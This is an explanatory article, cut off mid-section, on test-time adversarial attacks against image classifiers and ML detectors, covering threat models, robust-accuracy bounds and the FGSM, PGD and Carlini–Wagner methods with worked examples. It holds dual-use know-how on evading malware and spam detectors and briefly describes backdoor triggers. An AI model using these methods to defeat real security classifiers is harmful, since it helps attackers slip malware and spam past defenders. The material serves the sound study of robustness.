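# Test-time adversarial attacks as an optimisation problem, and the limits of adversarial robustness

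## What a test-time attack is and what counts as robustness

A test-time attack is a deliberate change to the input of a trained machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong output. The attacker changes only the input, for example by slightly adjusting brightness levels in a photograph, adding words to an email, or adding a few objects to a document that carries malware. If the change stays within stated bounds and the model makes a mistake, the altered input is an adversarial example. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to stay correct under every change within those bounds. Most research on robustness deals with image classifiers, where small changes are easy to define and measure.

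One reason to study test-time attacks is to defend against spammers and malware writers. Even without an attacker, they are useful because searching for the worst case finds failures that random testing misses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure.

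### A classifier and a four-pixel image

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values as a list of numbers, gives each class a score, and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the scores shift away from the correct class. The usual loss, cross-entropy, turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability.

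Take a grey image of four pixels with brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white): 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. The classifier has two classes, "cat" and "dog", and the right answer is "cat". Let the cat score exceed the dog score by

3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 4x₄ − 0.5

where x₁ to x₄ are the pixel values. For this image the margin comes to 0.5, the probability of "cat" to 62% and the loss to 0.47.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list with one number per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Training computes a gradient with respect to the weights. An attacker uses the same calculus but holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the pixels. Here each pixel moves by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss:

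| Pixel | Original value | Gradient of the loss | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −1.13 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | +0.76 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.38 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | +1.51 | +0.1 | 0.5 |

The margin falls by 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1 + 4) = 1, to −0.5. The loss rises to 0.97 and the answer becomes "dog". Brightening all four pixels by 0.1 would have left the margin at 0.3 and the answer correct. Of the sixteen ways to move every pixel up or down by 0.1, only three flip the label. The perturbation works because the change to each pixel lowers the margin, and in an image with thousands of pixels, thousands of these small effects can add up.

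Norms measure how large a perturbation is. Suppose an attack changes four values by 0.1 each. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.1. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.4. The choice of norm affects what an attacked image looks like. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks as a faint blur over all pixels, and ℓ1 attacks as strong changes to a few pixels that look like salt-and-pepper noise.

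### Attacks on inputs and attacks on training data

Poisoning differs from a test-time attack in that the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the model learns something wrong. A backdoor attack also involves changing the input at test time, but it relies on a weakness created beforehand by tampering with the data or the model. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. Biggio and Roli reproduce the example of a stop sign that the model classifies as a speed limit sign when the trigger is on it. A test-time attack needs no such preparation and exploits weaknesses left by ordinary training.

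Test-time attacks have an older name, evasion attacks, which is still in official use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the summary in the OECD's AI Policy Navigator, the taxonomy covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on models that predict or classify.

### Two discoveries in 2013

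Evasion attacks began with spam. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word. The attacker starts with the words that have the largest weights. Many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade, and for a while the evidence seemed to support this. Biggio and Roli cite a 2013 study by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov in which the most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of the malicious files past a nonlinear malware detector, but that strategy was suited to linear classifiers.

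Šrndić and Laskov also co-wrote the paper that ended the hope, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013. Its attack uses the gradient of the classifier's score to choose changes to an input, within a maximum distance from the original. On handwritten digits, this turned a "3" into an image that a linear classifier reliably labelled a "7", though the image only weakly resembled one.

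Their main test was a detector of malicious PDF files that counts how often each of about 100 keywords occurs. The attack could only raise these counts, because removing content can corrupt a PDF while adding it is easy. A linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary), set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, missed almost every malicious file after the attack added 5 to 10 keywords. Attackers without access to the detector succeeded only slightly less often by designing the attack on a substitute, trained on 100 files that they labelled by querying the detector.

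In the paper, neural networks at first seemed much more robust than support vector machines. The networks' scores were almost flat around many malicious files, so the search had no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files, evasion became far more successful. The networks had seemed robust because the search was failing, an early instance of gradient masking.

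Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness while studying what deep networks learn. They looked for the smallest change, in the ℓ2 norm, that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes were almost invisible. They named the altered images "adversarial examples" and reported that they could produce one for every sample they tried, both on small networks for handwritten digits and on AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs. They made AlexNet label a series of unrelated photographs as "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file.

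The comparison with random noise is the clearest evidence that the direction of a change matters more than its size. Digits under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them were still classified correctly 51% of the time, while adversarial digits with roughly one sixteenth of that distortion were always misclassified.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example made for one network often fools another. The effect was weak at the smallest distortions. Examples made for one digit network caused 5.9% errors on a network trained on entirely different images, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to 0.1, the error rate was 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers are also vulnerable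 to adversarial examples, so the problem is not specific to deep networks.

### Threat models and budgets

An attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and no classifier should still label it a cat. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

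An attacker can aim for any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). In malware detection, only one kind of error may matter, because an attacker gains from having a malicious program classified as harmless but usually not from the reverse.

A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its weights and defences, while a black-box attacker can at most send queries and observe the answers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that most evaluations assume a white-box attacker because this permits the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately. Carlini and colleagues add Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. A defender may still keep replaceable information secret, such as fresh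 random numbers for each input.

The perturbation set S contains the changes the attacker may make. For images, S usually contains every perturbation whose ℓp norm is at most a budget ε, and researchers choose ε small enough that the true label should stay the same. The constraints differ in other domains. For example, a malware author may change a program as much as he likes, as long as it still does its damage.

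Most experiments use one of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 input values. ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1,000 classes, and models commonly take its images at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with budgets that have become standard: 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm on ImageNet. Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight steps. Half that budget is ample against an ordinary network. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked an undefended ImageNet model at 4/255 and needed a median of three gradient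 steps per image.

These budgets are conventions, and some researchers dispute them. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls 8/255 on CIFAR-10 unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors spot the altered images almost perfectly. Carlini and colleagues concede that ℓp budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test, because a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. That seems a fair defence of the test, though it gives no reason to trust a model that passes.

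### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in S, which is hard to compute because there are so many perturbations to check. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, which gives up to about 10^3,780 candidate images for a single test image. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. In practice, researchers compute upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy.

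If an attack finds an adversarial example for an input, the model is not robust on that input, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on the example. If the attack finds none, there may be none, or the search may have been too weak. The empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attack, is therefore an upper bound on the robust accuracy.

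A certificate gives a lower bound. It is a proof, for one input, that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the prediction. For the four-pixel classifier the proof takes one line: a change of at most ε per pixel can lower the margin by at most 10ε, so below ε = 0.05 a margin of 0.5 cannot reach zero. Deep networks allow no such shortcut, and methods of proof for them often fail on inputs that are in fact robust. The share of test inputs with a correct prediction and a proof, the certified robust accuracy, is never higher than the robust accuracy if the proofs are sound. Altogether:

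certified robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

Suppose a model classifies 100 test images correctly. An attack breaks 30 of them, and a verifier, a program that tries to prove robustness, succeeds on 50 others. The robust accuracy on these images is then between 50% and 70%, because the status of the remaining 20 is unknown. A stronger attack may break some of those 20 and lower the upper bound, and a tighter proof may cover others and raise the lower bound. If the attack breaks an image that the verifier has proved robust, one of the two programs has a bug, so it is worth attacking even models that come with proofs.

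The lower bound holds against any attacker who respects the budget, even one using a method not yet invented. The upper bound may fall when a new attack appears, because it reflects a fixed set of attacks, as *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) stresses. But Croce and colleagues found that attacks typically give estimates much closer to the true robustness. They left certificates out of their leaderboard because proofs often underestimate robustness badly, especially for models not trained for certification.

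Each of these figures also applies only to a particular ε. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting robust accuracy over a range of ε, because a classifier that is more accurate than another on clean inputs may be less accurate under attack.

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. A program that answers "cat" to everything would have a certificate of unlimited size on every CIFAR-10 image but be right on only one in ten. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts only inputs that the model also classifies correctly. Researchers can check this on a test set with known labels, but not on a new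 input after deployment. Even on the test set, the count relies on the assumption behind S that no allowed change alters what the image shows.

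## Stating the attack as a maximisation over perturbations

Robust accuracy depends on the worst perturbation in S for each input. To find it, an attacker has to solve

max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y)

Here x is the original input, y its correct label and L the loss. The attacker adds the perturbation δ, a list of numbers with one for each input value, to x. The model's list of class scores for the perturbed input is f(x + δ). The attacker varies only δ. For images, S usually also excludes any δ that would push a pixel below black or above white.

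The earlier attack on the four-pixel image is the exact solution for a budget of 0.1 per pixel. An attacker who only needs an error can stop at the first δ that changes the label, but a defender who wants to show that no δ does so needs the true maximum, or at least an upper bound on it.

### Smallest perturbations and chosen targets

Chan (2020), in *Lecture 33 Overview*, part of a course at Purdue University, distinguishes maximum-loss, minimum-distance and regularised attacks. The formula above is the maximum-loss form. The minimum-distance form is

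min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) gives a label other than y

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation in some norm. Szegedy and colleagues used a version of it in 2013. It needs no budget, and its exact solution settles the matter for every budget at once, because a model is robust at x under a budget ε exactly when the smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε. With one such distance per test image, a researcher can plot robust accuracy against ε.

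The maximum-loss form is better when the threat model fixes a budget, as on public leaderboards, and for adversarial training, which needs a loss to minimise. The minimum-distance form is better for comparing models when it is unclear which budget matters. Carlini and colleagues list both the average worst-case loss and the mean or median smallest distance as common measures of robustness. The mean distance can be misleading. Suppose one model has smallest distances of 0.01 and 0.19 on two images, and another has 0.05 on both. The first model has twice the mean distance, but an attacker with a budget of 0.03 can break it on one image and can't break the second model on either.

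The condition that the label must change is hard to use in a search because it is either met or not. An attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner therefore uses the regularised form, which minimises ‖δ‖ + λF(x + δ). F measures how close the prediction is to the label the attacker wants, according to course slides from Tulane University. The weight λ sets how much F counts relative to the perturbation's size. If λ is too small, the perturbation stays too small to succeed, but an overly large λ makes it bigger than necessary.

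A targeted attack replaces the correct label with a chosen wrong label t and reverses the direction of the search:

min over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), t)

The targeted form is the right one when only one wrong answer is useful to the attacker, for example when an intruder must pass as a particular employee. The untargeted form is the stricter test, but it also counts harmless errors, such as mistaking one breed of terrier for another. Since every successful targeted perturbation is also an untargeted success, a model's true accuracy cannot be higher against untargeted attacks than against targeted ones. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point to published results that nonetheless report higher accuracy against untargeted attacks. They call this hardness inversion and take it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation, for instance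 one in which the search got stuck.

### A smooth loss in place of the error count

Robust accuracy counts errors, but the attacker maximises a loss because the error count gives a search no direction to follow. If the attacker brightens only the fourth pixel of the four-pixel image, the error count is 0 at changes of 0.05 and 0.1, then jumps to 1 just above 0.125. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The cross-entropy rises from 0.47 with no change to 0.55 at 0.05 and 0.64 at 0.1, so the attacker can tell that the change is in the right direction.

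Cross-entropy is a stand-in for the error count. The margin loss, the negative of the margin, is a closer stand-in because it is positive exactly when the model is wrong. With two classes, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which rises whenever the margin falls, so both losses have the same worst perturbation.

With more than two classes, cross-entropy and the margin can rank perturbations differently. Suppose there are ten classes and two candidate perturbations, both of which leave the correct class with a score of 2. Under the first, all nine wrong classes score 1.9. The model is still right, by a margin of 0.1, but the cross-entropy is 2.21 because the nine wrong classes share most of the probability. Under the second, one wrong class scores 2.1 and the other eight score −3. The model is now wrong, but the cross-entropy is 0.77. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose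 the first perturbation and fail, while an attack on the margin would choose the second and succeed. A ten-class model is certainly right when the cross-entropy is below ln 2 (0.69), certainly wrong when it is above ln 10 (2.30), and could be either in between.

Cross-entropy also flattens out when a model is very confident. In the two-class case, its slope with respect to the margin is about 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 but only about 0.000000002 at a margin of 20, so small that rounding errors can exceed it. The hinge loss, which *Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2024) lists among the common training losses, is completely flat once the margin exceeds 1. The margin loss itself has no such plateau, though the network's scores may still be flat. The choice of loss affects how well a search works, but not the robust accuracy it is used to measure.

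### The linear case, solved exactly

For a linear model, no search is necessary. Let the margin be w·x + b, the sum of each input value times its weight, plus a constant. A perturbation δ changes the margin by w·δ, whatever x is. The dual norm of w is the largest value w·δ can reach when δ has size at most 1, so with a budget of ε, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε times the dual norm of w.

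The dual norm depends on the norm that limits the attacker. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each input value can move by up to ε independently of the others, so the attacker moves each one by the full ε against the sign of its weight. Each move lowers the margin by ε times the absolute weight, and the total is ε times the ℓ1 norm of w. Under an ℓ1 budget, the absolute changes can add up to at most ε, so the attacker lowers the margin most by changing only the input value with the largest absolute weight, and the dual norm is ℓ∞. Under an ℓ2 budget, the dual norm is also ℓ2.

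The table is for a linear model of CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 weights, each either 0.01 or −0.01. It uses the two standard CIFAR-10 budgets and an ℓ1 budget of 12, which Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) adopted in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*.

| Budget | Worst perturbation | Dual norm of the weights | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Every value moves by 8/255 against the sign of its weight | ℓ1: 30.72 | 0.96 |
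| ℓ2, 0.5 | Values move in proportion to their weights | ℓ2: 0.554 | 0.28 |
| ℓ1, 12 | The budget goes to the largest weights | ℓ∞: 0.01 | 0.12 |

Random noise of the same size as the perturbation in the first row moves every value by 8/255, up or down with equal probability. Each value still shifts the margin by 0.0003, but about half of the shifts raise it and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical net effect is ε times the ℓ2 norm of the weights, or 0.017. The worst perturbation has about 55 times that effect, a factor equal to the square root of the number of values, 3,072.

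For d weights of equal size, the worst-case effect grows in proportion to d and the effect of random signs only in proportion to √d, so their ratio is √d. The ratio would be 388 for an ImageNet model with 150,528 input values and equal weights. It is smaller when the weights are unequal, and falls to 1 if the model uses only one input value. This helps explain why heavy random noise often leaves a digit's predicted label unchanged while much smaller adversarial changes flip it.

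In high dimensions, a classifier can also be both accurate and fragile. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) describes a classifier that adds up d features, each only weakly related to the label, with an average signal of the order of 1/√d. The sum predicts the label well, but an attacker can fully reverse the evidence by shifting every feature by twice its average signal, and the required shift shrinks as d grows.

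Solving the same calculation for the perturbation size gives the answer to the minimum-distance form. For a linear model, the smallest perturbation that moves the input to the decision boundary has size equal to the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. For the four-pixel image, with a margin of 0.5, this is 0.091 in the ℓ2 norm and 0.125 in the ℓ1 norm, compared with the 0.05 already found for ℓ∞. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) applies the same ratio to other models, with the gradient at x in place of the weights. For a deep network the result is only an estimate, because the gradient changes as the input moves.

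### Why deep networks are harder

In a convex optimisation problem, any point that no small step can improve is also the best overall. Maximising a linear score over an ℓp ball (all perturbations up to a given size in an ℓp norm) is a convex problem, but maximising a deep network's loss over the same ball generally is not.

A single input value is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that after a change of δ, with a budget of 0.5 in either direction, a model's margin is

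0.3 − δ + 2 max(0, δ − 0.2) − 3 max(0, −δ − 0.2)

Each "max" is a unit that outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line, like the units in many deep networks. At δ = 0 the margin falls as δ increases, so an attacker who follows the gradient moves right. At δ = 0.2 the margin is 0.1, and any further step to the right raises it again. The attacker is stuck at a local maximum of the loss, where the model is still correct. The model makes an error at δ = −0.5, where the margin is −0.1, but an attacker moving there from δ = 0 would first see the margin rise to 0.5.

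A network with thousands of such units divides the space of perturbations into a huge number of pieces, each with its own slope. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran a gradient search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found many maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses. This suggests that a good search usually finds a loss close to the highest possible, at least on the networks they tested, though they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist.

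### The defender's problem and the order of moves

The defender chooses the weights, written θ, so that the worst case is as mild as possible:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The average is over the inputs and labels the model will meet, which in practice means the training set. The attacker's problem is called the inner maximisation because it is inside the brackets. Mądry and colleagues built their work on this formula and trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald. Similar problems occur outside adversarial learning. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya, 2019) describes a form of regression that picks the coefficients with the smallest error under the worst noise from an "uncertainty set", which corresponds to S.

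If the model is linear, the inner maximisation has a closed-form solution. In *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation*, Salehi and Hassibi (2020) replace each margin in the loss with the margin minus ε times the norm of the weights, which leaves an ordinary minimisation. Deep networks need a new search for perturbations at every training step.

A low value of the min-max objective limits how often any attacker who stays within S can succeed. A misclassified input has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, so if the average worst-case loss is 0.07, at most about 10% of the inputs can have an adversarial example. This bound holds only when the average is computed from the true maximum losses. An attack that finds lower losses underestimates the average.

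The "min" is outside the "max" because the attacker moves second. Suppose the defender can choose between two models, and each fails against one perturbation that the other resists. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender picks the model that resists the chosen perturbation and makes no errors. If the defender commits first, the attacker picks the perturbation that defeats the chosen model and always wins. The attacker never does worse by moving second, and the two orders give the same value only in special cases.

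Gilmer and colleagues argue that confusion about the order in which attacker and defender move has wasted effort. An attacker who follows a procedure that does not depend on the defender's model produces inputs with a fixed statistical pattern. The defender can collect samples and use them to train the model or a detector. Several early detectors did well against such attacks, but Carlini and Wagner then broke many of them with attacks designed to evade the detector. Whether these detectors had failed depends on which game their designers meant to play. In spam filtering, for instance, the game is repeated, and the defender can also respond to the attacker's last move. Most research on small perturbations assumes the harder case, where the model must withstand whatever attacks come after its release.

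### What to put in S

Everything so far works for any perturbation set. The usual choice, an ℓp ball, has practical advantages: anyone can check whether a perturbation belongs to it, the linear case has an exact solution, and a small enough ball contains only changes that a person would hardly notice. The trouble is that it leaves out many changes that a person would also ignore:

- **Movement.** Shifting a photograph by one pixel is barely visible, but next to a sharp edge it can turn a black pixel white, the largest change possible.
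- **Lighting.** Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the brightness range exceeds the standard ℓ∞ budget about threefold.
- **Patches.** A sticker of 5 × 5 pixels affects only 75 of the 3,072 values but may change each of them completely.

Raising ε until the ball includes all of these does not work, because it would then also contain images of other classes.

A different set fits some of these changes better. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that the rotations of an image do not form an ℓp ball but that researchers can bound the angle instead. The attacker then searches over one number rather than thousands and can try many angles. Wong (2020), in a doctoral thesis, measures a perturbation by its Wasserstein distance, roughly the amount of brightness moved times how far it moves. A one-pixel shift is small by this measure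 even where it changes single values a great deal. Maini and colleagues combine several ℓp balls into one set and take the worst perturbation found in any of them.

None of these sets captures the requirement that a change preserve an image's meaning. Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can specify this requirement formally. One could train a second network to judge whether two images show the same thing, but an attacker might then fool both networks at once.

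### Whether small-norm attackers exist

A different objection is that hardly any real attacker has to keep changes small. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by which inputs they may submit and looked for a plausible example of each type.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None that they found compelling |
| A given input with visible changes but the same content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
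| Any input that a person would not find suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past cameras and guards |
| Any input with the required content or function | Spam or malware |
| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The formula assumes that the attacker starts from a given input x, but a spammer writes the whole message and has no original to stay close to. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match does start from an original, but the changes need not be small, because viewers will put up with cropping and wide borders. Even the altered stop sign, the field's favourite example, fits the formula poorly, because an attacker who wants cars to miss the sign can knock it over, which works on every model and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

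Gilmer and colleagues also propose a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small perturbations reduce clean accuracy, so they make this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, partly disagrees. He thinks security depends less on how many errors a model has than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack should reflect how often attackers turn up. Suppose a defence lowers clean accuracy from 95% to 85% and raises accuracy under attack from 0% to 50%. It improves overall accuracy only if more than one input in six comes from an attacker. In a comparison that the paper reproduces, the threshold for one defended model was 7.1%.

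In the paper's own experiment, Gilmer and colleagues tested a defended model by Mądry and colleagues that classifies the handwritten digits of MNIST. Nobody had then broken the model within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They let an attacker change the background pixels freely, but not the digit or its immediate surroundings. A person could still read every digit, but the model's accuracy under attack was 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line at a random angle across the image without access to the model's weights, needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

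Carlini and colleagues, however, defend ℓp budgets as a minimum test. In some cases this follows logically, because if one perturbation set contains another, the maximum over the larger set is at least as high. An attacker who uploads an image file and must preserve its content can make any tiny change to the pixels, among other changes, so a model that fails the ℓp test also fails against this attacker, provided he knows the model well enough to find the perturbation. The argument does not apply to an attacker with a sticker, who controls only part of the scene and cannot set each pixel that the camera records. Mangal and colleagues concede that the ℓp attacker is unrealistically strong in this respect.

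The MNIST experiment shows that a model can pass the ℓp test and still have little protection. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the 2014 paper that popularised ℓp attacks used them as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, in the hope that a solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best defences trained models directly against the ℓp attack, and their robustness did not seem to carry over.

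## Searching for the worst perturbation

An attack on a deep network approximately solves the inner maximisation. Attacks differ mainly in whether they guide the search with the gradient of the loss, the model's scores, or only its final label.

### A single step along the gradient

The cheapest attack treats the network as linear around x. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then for small δ

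L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + g·δ

Only g·δ depends on the perturbation, so the exact solution for a linear model carries over, with the gradient in place of the weights. Under an ℓ∞ budget it is

δ = ε · sign(g)

Here sign(g) replaces each positive number in the gradient with +1 and each negative one with −1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced this attack as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs one gradient per image. Under an ℓ2 budget, the solution is the gradient rescaled to length ε. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also describes this variant.

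The earlier attack on the four-pixel image was FGSM with ε = 0.1. For that classifier, as for any logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the budget. In the FGSM paper, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which the attack raised to 99% at ε = 0.25. Deep networks are not linear, but FGSM's linear approximation was good enough to make a deep digit classifier misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images at the same ε.

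FGSM can fail badly if the slope changes within the budget. In the earlier example with a single input value, the margin was 0.3 at δ = 0 and fell as δ increased, so FGSM with a budget of 0.5 jumps to δ = 0.5. The margin there is higher, at 0.4, whereas a step to δ = −0.5 would have caused an error. This probably explains why, in ImageNet results quoted in the 2018 survey, FGSM caused an error rate of 63–69% at every budget from 2 to 32. A budget of 32 allows every perturbation that a budget of 2 allows and far more, but a single long step can miss the ones that cause errors.

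### Many small steps and several starts

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and computes a new gradient after each. (It descends on the negative of the loss, hence the name.) For an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Pick a random perturbation in S as the starting point.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbed input.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
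4. Project the result back into S, which means replacing it with the nearest allowed point. Here it is enough to clip each value to within ε of the original and to the range between black and white.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, for instance 20 or 100.
6. Start again from a new random point. The attack succeeds if any of the runs finds an error.

For a pixel with an original value of 0.8, a budget of 0.1 allows values from 0.7 to 0.9. If the run starts at 0.77 with a step of 0.04, and the loss keeps rising as the pixel gets darker, the pixel moves to 0.73 and then to 0.69, which the projection corrects to 0.70.

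Step 3 is steepest ascent for the ℓ∞ norm because, of all moves that change each value by at most α, it raises the linearised loss the most. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker instead moves a distance α along the gradient itself. The projection then shrinks any perturbation longer than the budget. With a budget of 0.5, for example, it multiplies a perturbation of length 0.8 by 0.625.

Restarts matter because the starting point can determine which maximum a run reaches. Suppose the attacker may change a single input value by any δ between −1 and 1, the loss is δ² + 0.2δ, and the model errs when the loss exceeds 1. The loss is lowest at δ = −0.1 and rises on both sides. A run that starts below −0.1 moves left to increase the loss and ends at δ = −1, where the loss is 0.8 and the attack fails. A run that starts above −0.1 ends at δ = 1, where the loss is 1.2 and the attack succeeds.

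The failing starts cover a length of 0.9 out of 2, so one run fails with probability 0.45. Five independent runs all fail with probability 0.45⁵, or about 0.02. Random guessing would be much worse, because only values of δ above 0.905 cause an error, and a guess lands there less than 5% of the time.

Restarts help much less when few starting points lead to an error. If only one start in a thousand does, a hundred restarts still find no error about 90% of the time.

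### What 100,000 restarts can show

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times per image, and the runs ended at scattered maxima with similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD would resist all such attacks.

The restarts can't prove that PGD found the global maximum. If none of 100,000 independent runs reaches a given maximum, probably fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to it, but this puts no limit on how high the loss is there. The runs also shared the same loss function and source of gradients, so a flaw in either would affect them all.

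Later tests of the same networks support the conjecture only in part, because PGD came close to the best known result on both networks but missed some errors. On the digit network, accuracy under attack was 89.62% in the defence's original evaluation. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, lowered this to 88.56%, so the original evaluation had missed an adversarial example for about one test image in a hundred. On the CIFAR-10 network, four attacks together lowered accuracy from 47.04% to 44.04%.

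### The Carlini–Wagner attack

PGD works on the maximum-loss form of the problem. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use the regularised form, with a chosen wrong label t. Their ℓ2 attack, which they built to test (and break) a defence called defensive distillation, minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(highest score of any class except t − score of t, −κ)

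The constant c is the weight called λ earlier. The second term falls as the score of t approaches that of the highest-scoring other class. With κ = 0, it stops falling once the two scores are equal. With a larger κ, it keeps falling until t's score is higher by κ, which produces adversarial examples that the model misclassifies with more confidence.

The four-pixel classifier shows the effect of c. With "dog" as the target, c = 0.02 is too small, because the best δ leaves a margin of 0.2 and the classifier still outputs "cat". At c = 1/30, the margin reaches zero with a perturbation of length 0.091, the smallest possible in the ℓ2 norm. For a deep network nobody knows the right c in advance, so Carlini and Wagner looked for it with 20 rounds of binary search. Each round took 10,000 gradient steps, for a total of 200,000 steps per image and target.

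The attack also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies in that range, and search over w. This removes the need for clipping, which can interfere with optimisers that carry over part of their previous update.

Carlini and Wagner's most influential result may be their comparison of seven loss functions on handwritten digits. With randomly chosen targets, the score-based loss above and cross-entropy both succeeded every time, but the average perturbation had length 3.47 with the score-based loss and 4.35 with cross-entropy. Three losses based on the model's probabilities succeeded only about half the time. For cross-entropy, they measured an average gradient of around one millionth at the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too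 large later on, when the search does little to keep the perturbation small.

### An automatic step size and a scale-free loss

Users of PGD have to choose the step size. If it is too small, the run ends before making much progress, and if it is too large, the run can repeatedly overshoot a maximum. Croce and Hein (2020) automated the choice in Auto-PGD (APGD), a variant they introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

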